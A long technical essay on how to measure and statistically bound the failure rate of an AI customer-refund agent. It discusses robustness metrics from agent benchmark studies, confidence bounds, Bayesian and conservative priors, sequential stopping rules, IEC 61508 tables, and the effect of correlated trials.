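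Outcome consistency across repeated runs of the same task was low to modest for all the models, and even recent ones did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. Agents tended to use similar kinds of action across runs but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to approach a task.

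Paraphrases caused the clearest differences between models. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on the airline tasks, but several lost a lot on GAIA. The researchers attribute this to the airline agent having only a few valid actions, whereas an agent searching the web may run a completely different search when the wording changes slightly. Refunds are more like the airline tasks, which is encouraging for the shop. However, incorrect charges and refunds were also the most common rule violation on those tasks.

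Most models scored close to the maximum with tool faults and changed formats. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents cope with technical failures better than with rephrased instructions, but their method may explain part of this. In the published pseudocode, the program that creates a fault also retries the call up to three times, with chances of recovery of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The agent sees an error only if all three retries fail. With a fault rate of 0.2, the probability of that is 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 2.1% per call. In a task with ten calls, the agent has an 81% chance of never seeing an error, so even an agent that gave up at the first error would keep about 81% of its successes. Most models did better than that, but the test was much milder than a fault rate of 0.2 suggests.

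The researchers also acknowledge that they used only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each, and that a temperature of 0 may make agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy. Their format changes did not include larger ones, such as a database with a new structure. Princeton University's *NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment on draft guidance that draws on an earlier round with 14 models, calls the findings preliminary. *New Paper*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, advises deployers to build their own evaluations.

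### A perfect score that hides changes

The study measures robustness by dividing accuracy under changed conditions by accuracy under the original ones. Any result above 1 counts as 1:

robustness = min(accuracy after the change / accuracy before it, 1)

Suppose an agent always succeeds on 60 of 100 tasks and always fails on the other 40. After a paraphrase, it fails on 10 tasks it used to complete and succeeds on 10 it used to fail. Its accuracy is still 60%, so its robustness is a perfect 1, even though the paraphrase changed the result on 20 tasks. Success on those tasks depends on the wording, which is the kind of systematic failure a tester wants to find.

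The formula can also make an unaffected agent look fragile. Because it counts gains as 1 but counts losses in full, chance variation pulls the average score below 1. Suppose an agent with 70% accuracy and an outcome consistency of 0.5 runs each of the 26 airline tasks five times before a change and five times after. If the change has no effect, the agent's average robustness will still be only about 0.97 or 0.98, so a score slightly below 1 isn't evidence of a problem.

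The tester has to compare the differences between original and changed runs with the differences among runs of the same version. Counting the tasks that switch between success and failure is not enough, because single runs of a task also differ by chance. Two runs of agent A on the same request give different results 9.5% of the time, and two runs of an agent with an outcome consistency of 0.5 do so 25% of the time. If a paraphrase seemed to break 10% of the second agent's tasks and fix another 10%, chance alone could explain it.

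### The tests by Raj and colleagues

Raj and colleagues offer two statistical tests, and only one makes this comparison. The first test takes the results of the original run and the changed runs of each task, calculates how often pairs of runs agree, and averages this over all tasks. The null hypothesis, the claim that the test is meant to refute, is that all runs always agree.

This hypothesis is too strict to be useful for most agents. If it were true, no two runs would disagree, so a single disagreement refutes it without any statistics. Agent A would fail the test even if the tester changed nothing, because its results vary by chance, so failing doesn't show that the changed condition had any effect. An agent that failed every task would also pass, because its runs would all agree.

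The second test compares trajectories, the agent's sequences of actions. It requires at least two original runs and two changed runs of each task, and a measure of similarity between two sequences. The tester adds the average similarity among the original runs to the average among the changed runs, then subtracts twice the average similarity between an original run and a changed one. If the change makes no difference, all three averages are the same apart from chance, and the result is around zero. Ordinary variation between runs affects all three averages, so it doesn't move the result away from zero on average.

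The same calculation works for successes and failures if the similarity is 1 when two runs have the same result and 0 when they don't. For one task, the expected value is then 2(p₀ − p₁)², where p₀ and p₁ are the failure probabilities before and after the change. Squaring the difference prevents gains on some tasks from cancelling losses on others. If a paraphrase makes an agent always fail 10% of tasks that it always passed, and always pass another 10% that it always failed, the average is 2 × 0.2, or 0.4, while the robustness ratio is a perfect 1. The average is 0 for agent A, which a paraphrase doesn't affect.

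A difference in trajectories alone isn't a failure, since an agent can look up the order before or after the policy and still pay the right refund. Some changes in conditions also require different actions. When a coding agent has to fetch its task from an issue tracker, it must make calls it didn't need before, so the test should detect a difference however well the agent works.

Raj and colleagues applied their methods to two agents, one built on GPT-5-mini and the other on Kimi-K2, using sets of programming, data-processing and function-calling tasks. Results usually agreed 75% to 90% of the time when only the wording of the instructions changed. Changes to the tools or data could do more damage. With the issue tracker, the Kimi-K2 agent's success rate fell to about 25%.

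The agent's worst result was a 0.1% success rate when it had to write its function calls in XML instead of JSON (both are common formats for structured data). It left out brackets and mismatched the tags that mark where each item begins and ends, so the program that read its output could not process it. The same calls succeeded in JSON. This is a clear systematic failure, and a test that used only JSON would have missed it.

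The Princeton agents easily handled changed formats, but they only had to read times and names in a new style and use renamed inputs. They did not have to write in an unfamiliar format. The models were different too. A claim that an agent is "robust to format changes" therefore has to specify which formats.

Some of the changes altered the task. One published example asks the agent to fix how Django turns text into links when the text contains "&lt". The version with added typos drops the "&" from one of the expected results, a detail the agent has to get right. The agent failed this version, but the instructions were wrong. A shop that adds typos to customers' messages should likewise leave order numbers, dates and amounts unchanged so that it is still testing the same request.

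### Acting on a confirmed cause

Suppose fresh trials confirm that the agent fails on partial refunds in foreign currencies. About 25 of the 2,500 refunds each month will be of this kind. Each failure costs £50 to correct, so leaving the problem alone costs £1,250 a month and takes up half of the 50 corrections staff have time for.

The developer may be able to fix this failure. If the agent converts the currency before working out the partial amount and rounds wrongly, a small tool could do the calculation instead. The tester then reruns the orders that failed and tries new ones with the same combination, because a fix may work only for the examples the developer saw. The tester also needs a new random sample from the whole log, because a fix such as a longer instruction about currencies could make the agent worse at ordinary refunds.

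If a fix is too difficult or would take too long, the shop can exclude the condition. It rewrites the claim so that it no longer covers partial refunds in foreign currencies, and it adds a rule to the software that keeps the agent from paying them. Rewriting the claim alone would make the agent appear more reliable, but the same customers would still get the wrong refund.

Customers who are owed a partial refund in euros still need their money, so the shop has to route their requests to staff. This costs an extra £3.50 per request, or £87.50 a month, far less than correcting the failures. It is safer to check for these cases when the agent tries to pay, because a check on the first message would miss customers who ask for a full refund but are owed only a partial one under the returns policy. If the amount is less than the order total and the currency isn't pounds, the software stops the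 payment and passes the conversation to a person. The tester should include this handover in the next round of trials, since a faulty rule would let the old failures through.

The shop shouldn't rely on the agent to recognise these cases. Rabanser and colleagues asked their agents after each task how confident they were, and on the airline tasks most models' answers were no better than chance at separating successes from failures. A rule based on the currency and the amount doesn't depend on the agent's judgement, which is a good reason to look for the cause of a failure in conditions that ordinary software can check.

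## Bounding the failure probability from the number of trials

Once the developer has repaired the agent and the shop has routed the remaining bad cases to staff, the shop still needs to know how often the agent fails on all other requests. It can find out only from a fresh random sample.

To bound the failure probability from the results, the shop must assume, as the Bernoulli model does, that the tester draws every request at random from the operational profile and that the trials are independent. The same formulas then apply to agents A and B, because only the overall failure probability p matters. If the trials are correlated, the formulas usually understate the uncertainty.

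### When no trial fails

An agent with failure probability p completes n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. That is why an agent that fails on 5% of requests has only about a 5% chance of 59 successes in a row. For one that fails on 10%, the chance is 0.2%. A tester who sees 59 successes can conclude that the agent fails on less than 5% of requests, unless the tester was lucky in a way that happens at most about one time in 20. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of p at which that luck has a probability of exactly 5%:

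(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. The logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the 95% confidence bound is about 3/n. For 99% confidence, it is about 4.6/n.

| Trials, all successful | 95% upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 59 | 4.95% | 5.08% |
| 299 | 0.997% | 1.003% |
| 3,000 | 0.0998% | 0.1% |

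The approximation is always slightly too high, so it errs on the safe side.

If an agent succeeds in all five runs of a task, its failure probability on that task could still be as high as 45% (first row). Agent D, which fails 40% of the time on its worst task types, would still succeed in all five runs of a task of one of those types about 8% of the time.

### When some trials fail

The mathematical models don't require a record without failures, contrary to what Daniels and Tudor write, but a failure makes the test longer. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, calculate that either 4,603 demands without a failure or 6,636 demands with one failure support a bound of 0.001 at 99% confidence.

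With r failures in n trials, the tester looks for the value of p at which r or fewer failures would have a probability of 5%:

Σ (n choose i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed from i = 0 to r

This is the Clopper–Pearson bound, published in 1934. Statisticians call it exact because it is at least as high as the real failure rate in at least 95% of uses, whatever that rate is. When r is above zero, p has no simple formula, but a spreadsheet can calculate it as BETA.INV(0.95, r + 1, n − r).

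The table lists how many trials a tester needs to show, at 95% confidence, that an agent's failure rate is below 1%. The last column gives the chance that an agent with a true failure rate of 0.25%, a quarter of the target, will pass.

| Failures allowed | Trials needed | Highest observed rate that passes | Chance that the 0.25% agent passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 0% | 47% |
| 1 | 473 | 0.21% | 67% |
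| 2 | 628 | 0.32% | 79% |
| 3 | 773 | 0.39% | 87% |
| 4 | 913 | 0.44% | 92% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 0.48% | 95% |

The shortest test rejects this very good agent more than half the time. A tester who expects a few failures should choose a lower row before starting.

The shop's own test has 3,000 trials. The agent meets the 2% target if at most 47 of them fail, an observed failure rate of about 1.6%. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% will almost certainly pass, and one with a true rate of 1.5% has about a 65% chance of passing.

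With the 0.1% limit for severe failures, however, an agent that fails severely on one request in 10,000 has a 26% chance of failing the test, even though its failure rate is a tenth of the limit. If the shop instead planned about 4,740 trials and allowed one severe failure, that chance would fall to 8%.

### Why the usual margin of error misleads

Many people learn a simpler formula, based on the bell-shaped normal distribution. If m is the observed share of failures, the 95% upper bound is supposed to be

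m + 1.645 × √(m(1 − m)/n)

If nothing fails, m is zero and so is the bound. Five successful runs would then prove that an agent never fails.

The formula is also inaccurate when there are one or two failures. For one failure in 100 trials, it gives an upper bound of 2.6%, but the exact bound is 4.7%. The two-sided version runs from −0.95% to 2.95%, which includes impossible negative failure rates. The number of failures can't fall below zero, so when few failures are expected, the distribution of the count is lopsided rather than bell-shaped.

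Suppose an agent fails on 1% of requests and many testers each run 100 trials. About 37% of them will see no failures and calculate an upper bound of zero on the failure probability. Their method is supposed to give a correct bound 95% of the time, but here it does so only about 63% of the time.

The formula is much more accurate when there are dozens of failures. For 47 failures in 3,000 trials, it gives 1.94%, compared with an exact bound of 1.99%. But under the formula the agent would still pass with 48 failures, when the exact bound is 2.03%. The exact bound takes no longer to calculate, so there's little reason to use anything else.

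### What 95% confidence means

A 95% upper bound comes from a method that, over many repeated tests, gives a bound at or above the true failure rate at least 95% of the time. A bound of 2% for one agent therefore doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that its failure rate is below 2%. This is an easy mistake to make, and even Ladkin and Littlewood, in their guidance for engineers, describe 95% confidence as a chance of more than 19 in 20 that the software meets the condition.

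The difference can be large. Suppose the shop tries 100 agents, of which 10 fail on 1% of requests and 90 fail on 3%. It gives each agent 149 trials and keeps those that never fail, so every agent it keeps has an upper bound on its failure probability just below 2%. On average, 2.2 of the agents with the 1% failure rate and 1.0 of those with the 3% rate will pass, so an agent that passes has about a 70% chance of meeting the target. That chance would be lower if fewer of the 100 agents had the 1% rate.

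So the bound can't be the probability that the agent is safe, which also depends on how severe its failures are.

Littlewood and Wright also warn that people tend to treat a 99% confidence bound of 0.001 as if it were the software's actual failure probability, which the paper calls "dangerously misleading". The remaining 1% of doubt covers every value from 0.001 to 1. An operator usually wants to know how likely the system is to get through next year without a failure, and a confidence bound doesn't give that probability.

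### Bayesian predictions

To calculate such a probability, the tester needs a prior distribution, which describes what they believed about p before the test. Updating the prior with the test results gives a posterior distribution, which puts more weight on the values of p that made those results likely. The simplest prior is uniform and treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

After n successes and no failures, the posterior density of p is proportional to (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that the next m trials all succeed is the average of (1 − p)ᵐ over this distribution:

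∫(1 − p)ⁿ⁺ᵐ dp / ∫(1 − p)ⁿ dp = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

If all failure probabilities are considered equally likely before testing, then after n trials without a failure, the chance that the next trial succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). The chance that the next n trials all succeed is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or just over one half. An agent that has handled 299 requests without a failure therefore has a 99.7% chance of getting the next one right, but only a 50.1% chance of getting the next 299 all right. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach the same result for software that runs continuously, finding that a period without failures gives a 50:50 chance of another at least as long.

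The shop can use this to forecast severe failures, which is much more useful to the owner than "below 0.1% with 95% confidence". Suppose there are none in 3,000 trials, so the agent meets the 0.1% limit. With 30,000 requests a year, the expected number of severe failures is about ten, and the chance of a whole year without one is 3,001/33,001, or 9%. If the payment system blocks nine out of ten of them, as the shop assumed when it set this limit, the expected number that get through is about one a year, and the chance of none is roughly one half.

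The uniform prior also gives a probability that p is below the target. For a target of 1%, this probability reaches 95% after 298 successes with no failures, one trial fewer than the exact confidence bound requires. Littlewood and Wright prove that the difference is always exactly one trial, however many failures there are. The two methods therefore lead to nearly the same test, but only the Bayesian one gives a probability that the agent meets the target, and that probability is valid only if one accepts the prior.

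The uniform prior implies a 98% chance, before the test, that the agent fails on more than 2% of requests, which few people would believe if they thought about it. A shop that knows more can use a Beta(*a*, *b*) prior. After *r* failures in *n* trials, the predicted chance of failure on the next trial is then (*a* + *r*)/(*a* + *b* + *n*). This is the same as adding *a* imaginary failures and *b* imaginary successes to the record, and the uniform prior adds one of each.

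When real failures are rare, the imaginary failures assumed by a Bayesian prior strongly influence the estimate. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2018) explains why this is a problem for underwater robots. If a robot fails catastrophically, its engineers normally redesign it, and the old data no longer apply. The data for the current design therefore never include a catastrophic failure, and ordinary Bayesian estimates based on them are too optimistic.

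### The least favourable prior

In conservative Bayesian inference, the tester states only the beliefs they can defend, instead of a complete prior. They then use the prior that is least favourable to the agent among those consistent with these beliefs.

Suppose the shop is willing to say only that there is a 50% chance that the agent fails on at most 0.5% of requests. It wants to be 95% sure that the rate is no higher than 2%. The least favourable prior puts the first 50% at exactly 0.5%, the highest rate the statement allows, because a lower rate would fit a run of successes better. It puts the other 50% just above 2%, since an agent only slightly worse than the target is the hardest bad agent to expose. After n successes, the probability that the agent meets the target is at least

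0.5 × 0.995ⁿ / (0.5 × 0.995ⁿ + 0.5 × 0.98ⁿ)

The probability of the good case is 91% after 149 successes and reaches 95% after 194. If the shop initially gave the good case only a 10% chance, it would need 339 successes to reach 95%. This more cautious assumption requires a moderate number of extra trials, and anyone who doubts the result can dispute a single number, the starting probability.

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives an example that requires many more trials. An assessor wants at least a 99.01% chance that software will handle its next 46 demands correctly. With a uniform prior, the software must first handle 4,602 demands without a failure.

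The conservative assessor keeps only three facts from the uniform prior: a one-in-a-million chance that p is at most 10⁻⁶, a chance of about one in 10,000 that it is between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, and near certainty that it is above 10⁻⁴. The required number of demands rises from 4,602 to 46,861 because the least favourable prior puts almost all of the belief at a failure rate of about one in 4,200. Software with that rate has slightly too high a chance of failing in the next 46 demands, but it would get through 4,602 demands without a failure about a third of the time, so the original test does little to rule it out.

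Failures make the conservative result worse. With one failure, the assessor needs 52,320 demands under the conservative approach, compared with 9,229 under the uniform prior. If the dividing line were above about 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ instead of at 10⁻⁴, no number of later successes could offset a single failure.

The tenfold increase from conservatism is specific to this example, because the assessor starts out 99.99% sure that the software fails more than once in 10,000 demands. Someone with better evidence about how the software was built would state more favourable beliefs. Salako and Muhammad also stress that a prior is conservative only for a particular claim and a particular statistical model. It offers no protection if the trials are correlated.

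### Deciding when to stop

A confidence bound assumes that the tester fixed the number of trials in advance. Suppose a tester instead checks the bound after every trial and stops as soon as it drops below 2%. An agent that fails on exactly 2% of requests could then pass after 149 trials with no failures, after 236 with one, after 313 with two or after 386 with three. The agent has about a 5% chance of passing each of these checks on its own, but an 11% chance of passing at least one of the four. If the tester can keep adding trials without limit, the agent is certain to pass eventually.

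The shop's stopping rule also prevents a tester from restarting the test after each failure. Littlewood and Wright note that if restarts are allowed, any system will eventually pass, whatever its failure probability. An agent that fails on 5% of requests needs about 42,000 trials on average to produce 149 successes in a row. Running that many trials by hand would be a lot of work, but a team that runs its agent automatically every night could reach that number without noticing that it had kept restarting the test.

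The shop may stop its 3,000-trial test early and reject the agent once 48 trials have failed or one has failed severely, because the agent can then no longer pass. It may not accept the agent early just because the first 1,000 trials went well.

A tester who also wants to be able to accept early can use a sequential test, such as the one Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The tester chooses an acceptable failure rate, say 0.5%, and an unacceptable one, say 2%. After each trial, the tester works out how probable the results so far would be at each rate. The agent passes if they are at least 19 times as probable at 0.5% as at 2%, and fails if the reverse is true. Otherwise the test continues.

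Each success multiplies the ratio in the agent's favour by 0.995/0.98, or 1.0153, and each failure divides it by about 4. An agent that never fails passes after 194 trials, the same number as in the shop's conservative Bayesian example, because both require odds of 19 to 1 between the same two rates. Each failure adds about 92 trials to the number needed to pass. The test rejects an agent that fails three times in the first 82 trials.

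The test makes the wrong decision about 5% of the time for an agent that fails on either 0.5% or 2% of requests. On average it takes roughly 320 trials at the lower rate and 210 at the higher, while a test with a fixed number of trials and similar error rates takes about 525. But the tester can't then use the Clopper–Pearson formula to report a 95% bound, because the formula doesn't account for stopping early.

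A Bayesian posterior depends only on the results, so the reason for stopping the trials doesn't change it. I don't find this very reassuring when the vendor runs the test, because a vendor who can stop at any time can wait until the results look good, and the prior is then the only safeguard.

### Failures that the developer has fixed

Littlewood and Wright asked how long to retest the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor if it failed a test and the fault was then removed. The utility had agreed to run 5,000 realistic demands and accept no failures. That was slightly more demands than it needed to show, with 99% confidence, that the probability of failure per demand was below 0.001.

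One proposal was to treat the repaired software as new and repeat the original test. This ignores the failure, and an early failure is evidence that the software is poor. The proposal seems cautious because it also gives no credit for any successes before the failure. Littlewood and Wright instead count all the demands so far, including the failed one, and assume that the repair made no difference to reliability.

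The table gives the number of further failure-free demands required, starting from a uniform prior and an original test of 4,602 demands. The middle column is for an assessor who wants to be 99% sure that the failure probability is below 0.001. The last column is for one who wants a 99.01% chance that the next 46 demands will all succeed.

| First failure on demand | Further demands for the bound | Further demands for the prediction |
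|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,634 | 9,228 |
| 1,000 | 5,635 | 8,229 |
| 2,033 | 4,602 | 7,196 |
| 4,602 | 2,033 | 4,627 |

The rule for the bound makes the next test shorter than the first if the failure comes late, but the rule for the prediction always makes it longer. One failure doubles the expected failure probability, from 1/(n + 2) to 2/(n + 2), so the software needs about twice as many demands in total to bring it back down. Littlewood and Wright prefer the prediction rule for critical systems because it always penalises a failure and because the operator needs a prediction.

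The rule for the bound has another weakness if someone reads it as an ordinary 99% confidence test. Software with a failure probability of exactly 0.001 has a 1% chance of passing the first test, but it can still pass a second test after one failure or a third after two. Its total chance of passing any of the three is about 2%.

The authors argue that giving no credit for the repair is reasonable, because nobody knows how much the removed fault contributed, and some faults cause failures so rarely that removing them hardly helps. They admit that the rule is too lenient in one respect, because a repair can introduce a new fault and there is no limit to how bad that fault might be.

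This second worry is greater for an AI agent, since even a new sentence in its prompt can make it worse at ordinary refunds. Its earlier successes may then no longer be evidence of how reliable it is now. The shop can calculate the length of a new test and the length that Littlewood and Wright's rule requires, then run the longer one. For severe failures, a new test takes about 3,000 trials. If the first severe failure came on trial 1,000, their rule for a 95% bound requires about 3,740 more trials, so the shop would run those. If it came on trial 2,500, the rule requires only about 2,240 more, so the shop would run the new test of 3,000.

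The order of the trials also matters. In the reactor test, the demands were run in batches for convenience, one for each kind of accident. They were therefore not in random order, so stopping at the first failure would have been wrong. A shop that runs all its late-parcel requests first has the same problem and must finish the whole set before it counts failures.

### The requirements in IEC 61508

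Annex D of part 7 of IEC 61508 applies the same mathematics to existing software. It lists how much failure-free use a developer needs to claim each safety integrity level. The annex is informative, so developers do not have to follow it. The table is based on the copy in Daniels and Tudor, with one correction.

| Level | Failures per demand | Demands, 99% confidence | Demands, 95% confidence | Dangerous failures per hour | Hours, 99% confidence | Hours, 95% confidence |
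|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 460 | 300 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 4.6 million | 3 million |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 4,600 | 3,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 46 million | 30 million |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 46,000 | 30,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 460 million | 300 million |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 460,000 | 300,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 4.6 billion | 3 billion |

For SIL 1 at 99% confidence, the copy has 4.6 × 10⁵ hours. This can't be right, because the entry for 95% confidence is 3 × 10⁶ hours and higher confidence takes more evidence. Every other entry is 3 or 4.6 divided by the lower end of the range of failure rates. For SIL 1 that is 10⁻⁶ per hour, which gives 4.6 × 10⁶ hours.

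The annex uses the lower end, so it requires ten times as much evidence as a developer needs to show that software falls within the range at all. Ladkin and Littlewood use the upper end in their tables, so 30 demands are enough to show a failure probability below 10⁻¹ at 95% confidence. Someone who says that 300 successful trials "meet SIL 1" has therefore shown a failure rate below 1%, the threshold for SIL 2. For a refund agent, it's simpler to leave out the levels and state the failure rate.

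### How low a failure rate can testing show?

The last row of the table requires 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years. Two papers in 1993 examined what this means for life-critical software. One of them, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A single copy would run for more than a million years on average before its first failure, so testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

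They also looked at models that predict how reliability improves as programmers remove faults. These models don't help enough, because the remaining faults rarely cause failures. For one experimental program, finding the last fault that had to be removed would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in a different way. Without prior beliefs, an assessor must observe a billion hours without failure to have an even chance that the next billion will also be free of failure. Strong prior beliefs could replace some of the testing, but they must also be supported by evidence, and a developer's good record is weak evidence. If ten out of ten earlier products met their targets and the new one is comparable, the chance that it will meet its target is 11/12, or 92%. That would be encouraging for an office program, but it is far too weak to support a claim of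 one failure in a billion hours.

Neither paper rules out testing for modest targets. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini complain that others had wrongly credited them with setting a fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ failures per demand. What a tester can show depends on the system, the claim, the confidence required and the money available.

A refund agent is an easy case in most of these respects. Its target is a rate per request, so testers don't have to wait for years to pass. Butler and Finelli calculate how long it takes to show a one-in-a-billion chance of failure for a ten-hour mission if each test takes a tenth of a second. It takes over a million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second, but only 16 days for one that receives a single input a month. They warn that slower systems usually take longer to test, and that someone must also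 check each answer.

The shop's targets are far less demanding anyway. If a trial takes two minutes and the shop runs 50 at a time, 3,000 trials take two hours. If each costs 50p, the same as a live refund, the cost rises in proportion as the target falls:

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials without failure, 95% confidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 149 | £75 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | £1,500 |
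| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | £15,000 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | £1.5 million |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion | £1.5 billion |

A small shop can afford the trials in the first two rows and perhaps the third. An agent that could empty the shop's bank account might need as many as the fourth, but limiting what the agent can do would be much cheaper.

The costs leave out checking the results, which is likely to limit testing before the cost of running trials does. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011 that faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, and that the main doubt was now whether the test equipment and scoring could be trusted. If the shop's scorer misses one severe failure in five, 3,000 trials with none recorded support an upper limit of 0.125% on the severe failure rate, instead of 0.1%. More trials would lower that figure, but they wouldn't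 show how many failures the scorer misses.

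## When trials are not independent

All these bounds count each trial as independent evidence. Suppose a tester with a budget of 1,000 trials picks 20 of the shop's 100 types of request at random and runs one request of each type 50 times. There is a 32% chance that none of agent B's five bad types is among the 20. Then all 1,000 trials succeed, and the formula for a record without failures gives an upper bound of 0.3%, although B's true failure rate is 5%. This 95% bound is therefore too low for B about one time in three, when it should be too low at most one time in 20.

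The 50 runs of each type count as one piece of evidence, because B gives the same result every time. If the tester counts types instead of trials, there are 20 successes and the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or 13.9%. This bound is valid for any agent. An agent that fails on a task with probability p(x) passes all 50 runs of it with probability (1 − p(x))⁵⁰, which is at most 1 − p(x). So if its average failure rate is p, the chance of no failures on 20 randomly chosen tasks is at most (1 − p)²⁰. The bound is far too cautious if failures are purely random, since even an agent that fails on 1% of requests would almost certainly fail at least once in 1,000 trials.

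### How much a repeated run is worth

Most agents fall between these extremes, and the variance of the average shows where. Take n tasks with K runs each, and write R for the random term and S for the systematic term, so that R + S = p(1 − p). Averaging K runs of one task divides R by K but leaves S unchanged, because all K runs have the same p(x). Averaging over n independently chosen tasks divides both by n. If m is the share of all runs that failed, then

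Var(m) = S/n + R/(nK)

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the systematic share of the variance, S/(R + S). Substituting it gives

Var(m) = p(1 − p)/(nK) × (1 + (K − 1) × ICC)

If all nK runs were independent, the variance would be p(1 − p)/(nK). The effective number of trials is therefore

nK / (1 + (K − 1) × ICC)

With 100 tasks and ten runs each, this is 1,000 for A and 100 for B. For D, the in-between agent, it is 267.

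Mustahsan and colleagues use the correct variance when they discuss how to allocate a testing budget, but they recommend a margin of error that assumes all runs are independent. With an ICC of 0.774, their 3,392 runs of GPT-5 on the 53 easiest GAIA questions give only as much information about questions of this kind as 68 independent trials would, so that margin is about seven times too narrow.

If nothing fails, the tester has no ICC to put into the formula, and the safest choice is to assume a value of 1 and count only the tasks. If there are many failures, the tester can use a hierarchical bootstrap. METR (2026), a research group that measures what AI models can do, has about 230 tasks in roughly 80 families of similar tasks, and usually runs each task eight times. To find a margin of error, it repeatedly draws families at random with replacement, then tasks within them, then attempts,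 and redoes the analysis on each draw. The shop could do the same with types, orders and runs. The bootstrap doesn't work for a perfect record, because every sample drawn from it is also perfect.

### A sample of tasks or a complete list

The formula for Var(m) assumes that the tasks are a sample from a larger population. If the tester runs all 100 types, and requests of the same type are alike, the choice of types adds no randomness, so the systematic term drops out and the variance is R/(nK). For B this is zero. One run of each type always gives five failures, so the tester knows that the failure rate is exactly 5%. Treating the same result as 100 independent trials would give an upper bound of about 10%.

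A tester who covers part of a complete list gets part of this benefit. If an agent like B succeeds on all 20 types tested from a list of 100, the tester can rule out 13 or more failing types at 95% confidence, so the bound is 12% instead of 13.9%.

The shop nearly always has only a sample of orders, because next month's customers will bring new ones. Its list of 100 types covers every type, but orders of one type can still differ in ways that matter, such as whether a voucher has expired. The list still helps the tester choose trials, because taking the same number of orders from each type, rather than picking at random from the whole log, ensures that no type is left out.

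### Dividing a budget between tasks and runs

If the total number of trials, nK, is fixed, R/(nK) stays the same however the tester divides the trials among tasks. Only S/n changes, and it is smallest when every trial uses a new task. The table gives the effective number of trials for 1,000 runs.

| Tasks | Runs per task | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 500 | 2 | 1,000 | 500 | 766 |
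| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 100 | 267 |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 20 | 63 |

Running each task once is best for estimating the average, but separating random from systematic failure takes at least two runs per task. The shop can therefore run its 3,000 requests once each to test its claim, then rerun a random 500 of them to estimate how much of the failure is random and how much is systematic. The reruns don't count towards the 3,000.

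Preparing a new task can cost more than running it, because somebody has to work out the right answer. For a fixed sum of money, the most precise average comes from

K = √(cost of preparing a task / cost of a run × R/S)

The best number of runs per task for D is about four if preparation costs £4 and a run costs 50p, while for B it is always one.

### Trials that share an hour or a memory

Trials on different tasks can also depend on each other. Agent C fails whenever the ledger is under maintenance, which is 5% of the time. If the tester runs 3,000 requests in two hours with no maintenance, all of them succeed and the usual upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. But all 3,000 depended on the same state of the ledger, so they provide little more evidence about C than one trial would. If the tester spreads them over 60 short sessions at random times, they count as about 60 trials, and if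 none fail, the bound is 4.9%. The shop has excluded maintenance from its claim, but a slow model provider or a faulty search tool could have the same effect.

An agent that remembers earlier cases is harder to test. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) point out in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that such an agent is not the same test article from one week to the next, even if nobody has announced a change. If the shop's agent keeps notes on past refunds, the tester can make the trials independent by erasing the notes before each one, but this tests an agent with no history rather than the one customers will deal with after three months. To test the later agent, the tester needs several copies with separate histories. Trials on one copy share its notes, so the number of copies matters as well as the number of trials.

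### Doubts about independence

Even after all these precautions, a tester may not be certain that the trials are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, calculate how much this doubt matters. Their model has two unknowns, the probability that a trial fails and the probability that a trial fails if the previous one did. The trials are independent if the two are equal, and failures cluster if the second is higher, which is positive correlation. The assessor states how likely they think positive correlation is and how confident they are that the software meets a stated goal. The method then finds the least favourable prior that fits both beliefs.

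In one example, software passes 100,000 tests without a failure. If the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, the 99% upper bound on the failure probability is 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. If the assessor allows a 0.35% chance that the tests are positively correlated, the bound rises to 0.1, about 2,000 times as high. In the worst case, all the tests succeed or fail together, so 100,000 successes provide no more evidence of reliability than one.

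The same method applies to the shop's earlier conservative calculation. The shop gave a 50% chance that its agent fails on at most 0.5% of requests, and wanted to be 95% sure that the failure rate was no higher than 2%. The last column adds a 1% chance of positive correlation.

| Successes, no failures | Confidence if certainly independent | Confidence with 1% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 194 | 95% | 91% |
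| 250 | 98% | 92% |
| 500 | 99.9% | 81% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 25% |

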